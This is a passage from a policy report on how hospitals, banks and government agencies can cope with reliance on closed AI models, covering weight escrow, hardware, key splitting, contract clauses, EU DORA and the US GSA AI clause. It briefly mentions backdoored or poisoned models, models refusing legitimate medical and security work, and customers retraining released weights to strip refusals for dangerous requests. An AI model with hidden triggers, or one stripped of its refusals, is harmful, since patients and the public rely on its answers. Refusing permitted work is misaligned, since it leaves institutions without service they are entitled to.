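| 8 H800 GPUs | 640 GB | The model does not fit |
| 8 H200 GPUs | 1,128 GB | 128 GB |
| 16 H800 GPUs | 1,280 GB | 280 GB |
| 8 B300 GPUs | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB |

Eight H200s can hold the model but leave only about 15 GB of working space, because vLLM normally uses only 90% of a GPU's memory. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running a model of exactly this size, specifies 16 H200s or 16 H800s. The hospital could instead compress the model. According to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a similar model compressed to half a byte per parameter needs about 640 GB, so it fits on eight H200s. But compression can alter a model's answers, so the hospital would have to repeat its tests.

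A server with eight B300s weighs 168 kilograms and draws 14.5 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, its maker. A large hospital could house one but might not know whether one was enough to run a given model, because the leading American providers don't publish the size of their closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can reproduce, but its estimates for four Kimi models with a trillion parameters each ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. The escrow agreement should therefore state what equipment the model needs.

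Getting the equipment may take longer than getting the weights. New orders for B300s faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks in November 2026, according to a Taiwanese newspaper's report relayed in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) expected no quick relief because supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027.

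If the hospital that sorts emergency patients gets 60 days' notice and orders a server the same day, the server will arrive between day 182 and day 280, four to seven months after the model is gone. Moving to a new provider would have taken 123 days. For this hospital, relying on a deposit without reserved computing power is slower than changing provider.

Renting is quicker if a cloud company has GPUs to spare. Hyperstack, for example, prices 32 older GPUs, enough to run Kimi K3, at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 to reserve them for a year. Ten hospitals could share the GPUs and split the cost, because if each sorted 250 patients a day, together they would send fewer than two requests a minute. Without a reservation, they would compete for GPUs with all the failed provider's other customers. The provider's own GPUs might become free, but its creditors or cloud company would decide who got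 them.

### Arrangements that resemble escrow

| Arrangement | Who holds the copy | When the institution can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | An independent agent | After an agreed release event |
| Isolated deployment | The institution or its operator | Already, within the licence |
| Provider's archive | The provider | Only if the provider decides to offer it again |
| Open-weight fallback | The institution | At any time, within the licence |

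An isolated deployment avoids disputes over whether a release event has occurred, because the model is already running. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs American nuclear weapons, announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a news article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

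Anthropic's archive preserves the files but gives customers no right to them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the harm to users who value a particular model, research on older models and the models' possible welfare. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. The promise may end if Anthropic is liquidated, which is when a hospital would need the weights.

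An open-weight fallback is a different model, so the institution has to adapt its prompts and test the replacement in advance. Switching may involve little loss of quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as very near the frontier at release, and second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. However, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide. A defence ministry may not accept a Chinese model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) adds that developers may stop releasing new versions or tighten their licences, which would leave users at a "dead end". Users' existing copies would still run.

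For most hospitals, a tested open-weight fallback is probably a better investment than escrow. They would need similar hardware either way, but nobody has to agree to release an open-weight model. Escrow is worth the extra trouble when an institution has invested heavily in testing and approving one model, and approving a different one, even a good one, would take too long.

### Effect on the five sources of risk

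- **Backdoors.** Escrow does nothing about a backdoor already in the weights, because the deposited copy contains it too. If the agreement allows inspection, investigators could examine the exact version later with better tools.
- **Refusals.** The copy keeps its trained refusals. The hospital could loosen a deposited filter if the licence allowed it, but the licence could also repeat the provider's use restrictions.
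- **Remote updates.** The provider can't alter a deposited copy, so escrow preserves the version from before a bad update. The hospital can use that version only if the agreement treats such an update as a release event.
- **Drift.** Auditors could use the deposited copy as a reference. Gao and colleagues could test Llama services because Meta had published the weights, and an agent with enough computing power could run the same test on a closed model without showing anyone the weights.
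- **Provider exit.** Escrow helps most here, provided that the hospital has hardware and people to run the copy. It is no help if the hospital's own government forbids the model.

### Objections from providers and governments

Providers' main fear about escrow is theft, because every deposit creates another place the model could be stolen from. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the trained model is many providers' entire product, and that a rival could run a stolen copy at negligible cost.

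An escrow agent can reduce this danger by encrypting the weights and splitting the key among five holders, such as the provider, the customer, the agent, a regulator and a court, so that any three can rebuild the key. To split it, the agent sets the key as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the parabola. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two points are consistent with any key, so two holders learn nothing about it by pooling their points.

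If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each of the five shares, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three is about 1 in 100,000. If each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable on the day of a release, at least three will still be available 99.9% of the time. Requiring all five would protect better against theft, but a release would fail more than one time in five.

Splitting the key protects the weights only until they are released from escrow. After that, the customer could run them on sealed hardware, which decrypts them inside a protected area of the chip so that staff can send prompts but not copy the file. Researchers have broken into such protected areas, so sealing reduces the risk of copying but does not remove it. It also stops the customer from inspecting or retraining the model. The keys must work without the provider's servers, or the customer's copy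 would stop working if those servers shut down.

A government may object to the release of a powerful model abroad. Giving the weights to a French hospital, for example, could count as an export from the United States. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear whether the framework barred sharing models with foreign governments. The provider could seek permission when the escrow is set up and keep the deposited weights in the customer's country. Later sanctions could still stop an American provider or escrow agent from helping, so the release should not depend on either.

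The copy in escrow may also soon be several versions behind. The provider should refresh the deposit whenever the institution approves a new version, and the institution should keep using the old version until the agent has verified the new deposit. An older model is often good enough for an emergency. The hospital with 60 days' notice had a gap of 63 days to cover, and a model that sorted patients well in spring can probably still do so in autumn. An old model is riskier for a security team facing new attacks.

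Misuse after release is harder to prevent. A customer with full access to the weights could switch off the filters and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, including requests for help with biological weapons. A licence can forbid this, and sealed hardware can make it difficult. For the most dangerous models, a provider could reasonably refuse to release a copy to anyone who can't guard it properly.

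The two sides may disagree about whether a release event has happened. Contreras writes that agents avoid liability by withholding the deposit if the supplier objects, usually until a court orders its release. A hospital can't wait a year for a judgment, so customers usually ask for fast arbitration. They can also choose events that are easy to prove, such as a published retirement date. The agreement could also require the agent to release the copy before the dispute is settled. Providers would resist that, since nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Sealed hardware with keys that expire each month would make a mistaken release much easier to reverse.

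### Whether any leading provider has accepted escrow

Nobody has publicly documented a provider putting a leading closed model's weights in escrow for a public institution, though such an agreement could exist in a confidential contract. GovLoop's *Continuity by Contract* urges US agencies to pilot model escrow and says that AI contracts frequently lack such protections. Anthropic's archive of model weights gives customers no rights, yet Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, described even that as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

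The nearest precedent involves ordinary software. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and to give European partners the legal right to use the code if a court ever required the company to suspend its services. The announcement did not mention model weights. A year later, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported on a continuity partnership with Delos Cloud, a German company, and on AI models that customers can run on their own disconnected machines, but did not say whether the Swiss repository existed.

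Providers have little commercial reason to accept escrow while customers buy without it. But the delivery to Los Alamos shows that OpenAI will let its weights leave its premises for an important customer with strong security. A county hospital lacks both the bargaining power and the security. A health ministry or financial regulator might obtain a single deposit on behalf of hundreds of institutions, and could reserve the computing power to run the model.

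## Contractual guarantees

Few institutions can get a closed model's weights, even through escrow, so most depend on what the provider promises. A contract can require the provider to pay for some of the harm it causes, disclose facts, warn of changes and let the customer leave on agreed terms, but it can't change the model itself. If a hospital's AI assistant recommends a wrong dose, a warranty of accuracy may settle who pays, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

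### Promises a customer can check

Some breaches of contract are easy to detect. If a provider guarantees that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, a hospital can find any outage in its own logs. If the provider promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, the hospital can check the date on the email. But a customer cannot see whether a model has a hidden function, and tests for a covert loss of quality can raise suspicion without proving anything.

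A promise deters a provider less if the customer is unlikely to prove a breach. Suppose the provider gains G by breaking a promise, owes D if the customer proves it, and expects the customer to succeed with probability p. Breaking the promise loses money only if:

p × D > G

Contractual penalties alone make a breach unprofitable only if the provider can expect to pay more than it gains. For example, a provider might save $1 million by compressing a model it had promised not to alter, and owe $5 million if the customer proved it. The expected penalty is $4.5 million if the customer has a 90% chance of proving the breach, but only $500,000, less than the savings, if the chance is 10%. If customers could prove a backdoor only one time in 1,000, the penalty would have to be more than 1,000 times the gain. Fear for its reputation may still restrain a provider, but a contract doesn't bind a stranger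 who poisons web pages, and an honest provider could break its promise without knowing it.

A warranty against hidden functions is worth having because it lets the customer end the contract and claim damages if someone later finds a backdoor. But promises about the provider's conduct are usually more useful. For example, the provider can promise that two employees must approve any change to the weights, that it will log each change, and that an outside auditor may read the logs.

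### Clauses to negotiate

The wording below is illustrative, and a lawyer would have to adapt it.

| Clause | What the provider promises | Risks addressed | Proof of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and change notice | 60 days' notice before it changes the weights, instructions or filters; a report within one day of any urgent security fix | Remote updates, drift | A changelog entry or a clear shift in repeated tests, with no notice |
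| Testing and audit | The customer may test the live service at any time, and an independent auditor may inspect records every year | Backdoors, refusals, drift | The provider blocks the tests or turns the auditor away |
| Suppliers and training | A list of the companies and base models behind the service, and 30 days' notice of new ones or of further training | Backdoors, provider exit | Usually only an audit or a leak |
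| Suspension | To suspend only the accounts involved, after warning a named contact, unless delay would endanger people | Refusals, provider exit | Error logs and the lack of a warning |
| Transition | To continue the service on the same terms for 180 days after the contract ends, whoever ends it | Provider exit | The service stops early |
| Return of data | To export prompts, documents, settings and fine-tuning examples in an open format, then delete its copies | Provider exit | Missing or unreadable files; the customer can't see a failure to delete |

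The change clause has to cover every layer of the service. A clause that covered only new model versions would have missed Grok's failures in 2025, which began with changes to its instructions. The clause also works better for planned changes than for accidents, because a provider can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took weeks to understand the three faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

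A hospital that tests whether a model refuses questions about poisons will send many of them in a short time, which the provider might mistake for misuse. A contract that allows such tests should also exempt them from its suspension clause.

Contractual guarantees about suppliers become weaker further down the supply chain. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. A draft federal clause would have required the company to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, even though it used that provider under a click-through agreement it couldn't negotiate. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) adds that some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

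### What EU law requires in banks' contracts

The European Union makes many of these clauses compulsory in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. It regulates their contracts for digital services, which would include a hosted model. Open weights that a bank downloads and runs itself probably don't count as a service.

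Every such contract must specify where the provider delivers the service and stores data, whether it may subcontract, what level of service it owes, and when each side may terminate. The provider must help during an incident, and must return the bank's data in an accessible format if the contract ends or the provider becomes insolvent.

If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also contain:

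- precise performance targets;
- a duty to report developments that could materially affect the service;
- a duty to maintain and test contingency plans;
- rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its regulator;
- a transition period during which the provider keeps supplying the service while the bank moves.

The bank also needs an exit strategy for each of these functions. It must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them without disrupting its business, and test the plan. It must consider what it would do if the provider failed or the service deteriorated. The bank remains fully responsible to its regulator throughout.

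DORA is strongest on provider exit. It requires an adequate transition period but doesn't set its length, so a bank should work out how long it needs before signing. DORA doesn't specifically address refusals by a model, but a bank could include them in the performance targets, for instance by requiring the model to answer at least 999 of 1,000 agreed test questions. Audit rights help a bank check how a provider works, but even an auditor who reads every log may miss a hidden trigger in the model.

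A small bank would struggle to win these terms by bargaining alone, but because the law requires them, it can tell a provider that it cannot sign without them. European supervisors also oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, included 19 suppliers, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops foundation models.

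### US guidance and the GSA clause

An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-22, directs American federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example through contract terms on data portability, and to keep testing the AI they buy. The office's December 2025 guidance added documentation and disclosure requirements. Agencies must ask for a provider's acceptable use policy, so they should at least know its restrictions before they buy.

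GSA, the government's purchasing agency, went further with a draft clause in March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the clause, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the provider's discretionary policies.

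In its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group ARI expressed "grave concerns" about the draft's licence and other terms. Contractors objected to the draft's breadth and its ban on foreign AI components. In June, GSA removed the "any lawful" licence and the rule on refusals. The revised licence covered only the purposes set out in each contract and the features the provider sells commercially.

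GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. Published summaries do not mention either March provision returning. The clause is a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It also overrides conflicting click-through terms (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

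| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of harmful changes | Within seven days of identifying them | Within seven days |
| Government's right to test | Automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks | Automated tests |
| Government's right to stop using the model | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

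In seven days, the hospital that sorts 250 emergency patients a day would see 1,750. If an update raised the model's rate of serious mistakes from 2% to 3%, the model would make about 18 extra serious mistakes before the warning arrived. The contractor must also report a change that weakens safety guardrails, but the requirement doesn't expressly cover one that tightens them. An agency whose model began refusing more requests would have to argue that the model's performance had degraded.

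Proof of compliance consists mostly of documents, such as the subcontractors' attestations and due diligence records that Wiley lists. An attestation lets the agency hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

Critics still have objections to the final clause. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought that parts of the clause could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government. The clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could interpret in very different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, but thought the final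 version much better balanced than the first.

Congress has not settled whether AI suppliers may restrict lawful government uses. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 directed intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information, but WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the terms are not mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that such terms could make it easier to leave a vendor, but questions how hard agencies will push for them.

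For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an updated policy on autonomous systems. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The annual defence bill had not become law by early December, so the limits on use still depended on each contract.

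### Whether "any lawful use" prevents refusals

A term that permits "any lawful use" binds the company, but the model may still refuse. GSA's March draft banned refusals but did not require contractors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals learned in training would have remained. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the ban would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is in use.

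How much such a ban would help depends on what causes the refusals. A filter appeared to cause most of Claude Fable 5's medical refusals, so switching it off might have removed them. But even an open-weight Llama model refused some legitimate security work. A contract could require the provider to retrain the model, but the provider could not guarantee that the retrained model would answer every legitimate question.

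The term is still valuable to a customer, because a lawful use cannot breach the contract and the provider cannot cite its own policy as a reason to suspend the account. The Pentagon stood to gain more than most customers, since according to Judge Lin's findings the term would have completely removed Anthropic's two disputed restrictions.

Dropping a restriction can also remove a safeguard. If an agency has a filter switched off for a vaccine researcher, an intruder who steals the researcher's password can also use the model without the filter. The agency can partly compensate by checking identities more strictly and monitoring use itself. Disputes may also arise over what is lawful, especially where the law has not kept up with what AI can do. The contract should specify who resolves them and what the model may do in the meantime.

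A hospital can protect itself better with a narrower guarantee. It can list its critical tasks, set a maximum refusal rate for each on an agreed set of questions, and require the provider to fix any higher rate within hours. Its staff can then prove a breach by rerunning the questions.

### What damages cover

Suppose a payment company pays $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, for a model that screens payments for fraud. The model fails for eight hours, and the company stops processing payments until the model is working again. The company normally handles 3 million payments a day, so the outage blocks 1 million. Customers abandon one in ten of these, worth $40 each on average.

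Shops lose up to $4 million in sales, though some customers will buy later or elsewhere. The payment company loses its 1% fee on those sales, or $40,000, and spends another $500,000 on overtime and compensation. Its contract gives it a credit of 25% of the monthly fee if the service is available less than 99% of the time. An eight-hour outage in a 30-day month reduces availability to 98.9%, so the company receives a $25,000 credit, less than 5% of its $540,000 loss.

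If the contract makes this credit the only remedy, the company can claim nothing more. If it instead allows damages up to a year's fees, the $1.2 million cap would cover the whole loss, provided the company could prove it. Buyers should therefore check which losses the contract excludes as well as the size of the cap.

Suppose the hospital pays $300,000 a year, and its provider cuts off access without the 60 days' notice it promised. The hospital needs 123 days to replace the model. It would have gone 63 days without one even with proper notice, so the breach accounts for only 60 days. Sorting patients by hand over those 60 days takes about 1,000 extra hours of nursing time, which costs $60,000 at $60 an hour. A liability cap of one year's fees covers that. But if one patient waits too long and the hospital pays the family $3 million, it can't recover at least 90% of that payment under the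 same cap.

Providers have good reason to insist on liability caps, because one fault can affect many customers at once. If a faulty update led to a $3 million claim at each of 1,000 such hospitals, the total would be $3 billion, ten times what those hospitals pay in a year. A provider that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge far more or risk bankruptcy. Most hospitals would do better to negotiate for notice, a transition period and a tested fallback than for a higher cap, because these can prevent harm to patients, while damages are paid only after it occurs.

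### When the contract gives way

Sanctions can override a promise of continued service, and contracts usually excuse a supplier when the law forbids it to perform. A customer can limit the supplier's use of that excuse with a clause requiring it to name the law it relies on, suspend only what that law covers, and apply for any available exemption. Such a clause might have helped Nayara Energy in its dispute with Microsoft.

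If a provider becomes insolvent, a customer claiming damages usually has to wait behind many other creditors. A hospital with a valid claim for $300,000 would receive $15,000 if ordinary creditors got five cents on the dollar. Escrow can protect access to the model if the customer has arranged it properly, but data may need separate protection. In the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company, the judge appointed a privacy ombudsman because the privacy policy was ambiguous, according to a November 2026 notice on the page of Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Clear terms on who owns the prompts and when the provider must delete them would leave less for a court to decide.

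A state order can end the use of a model even when both parties want to continue. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) describes what the § 4713 designation required of Pentagon contractors whose contracts contained the standard supply chain clause. Regardless of any promise from Anthropic, they had to make a reasonable inquiry into their use of its products, report any use within three business days of finding it, and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten.

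Customers and providers can still agree in advance who bears the cost of such an order. The contract can require the provider to refund unused fees, return data and help with the move as far as the law allows. A low minimum purchase also limits what the customer could lose. In October 2026 GSA, which had suspended Anthropic's models in February, expanded its agreement with the company. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that federal agencies get 40% off usage charges with no minimum purchase. If an agency had to stop using Claude again, it would not owe a minimum payment for a model it could no longer use, but it would still have to replace the model.
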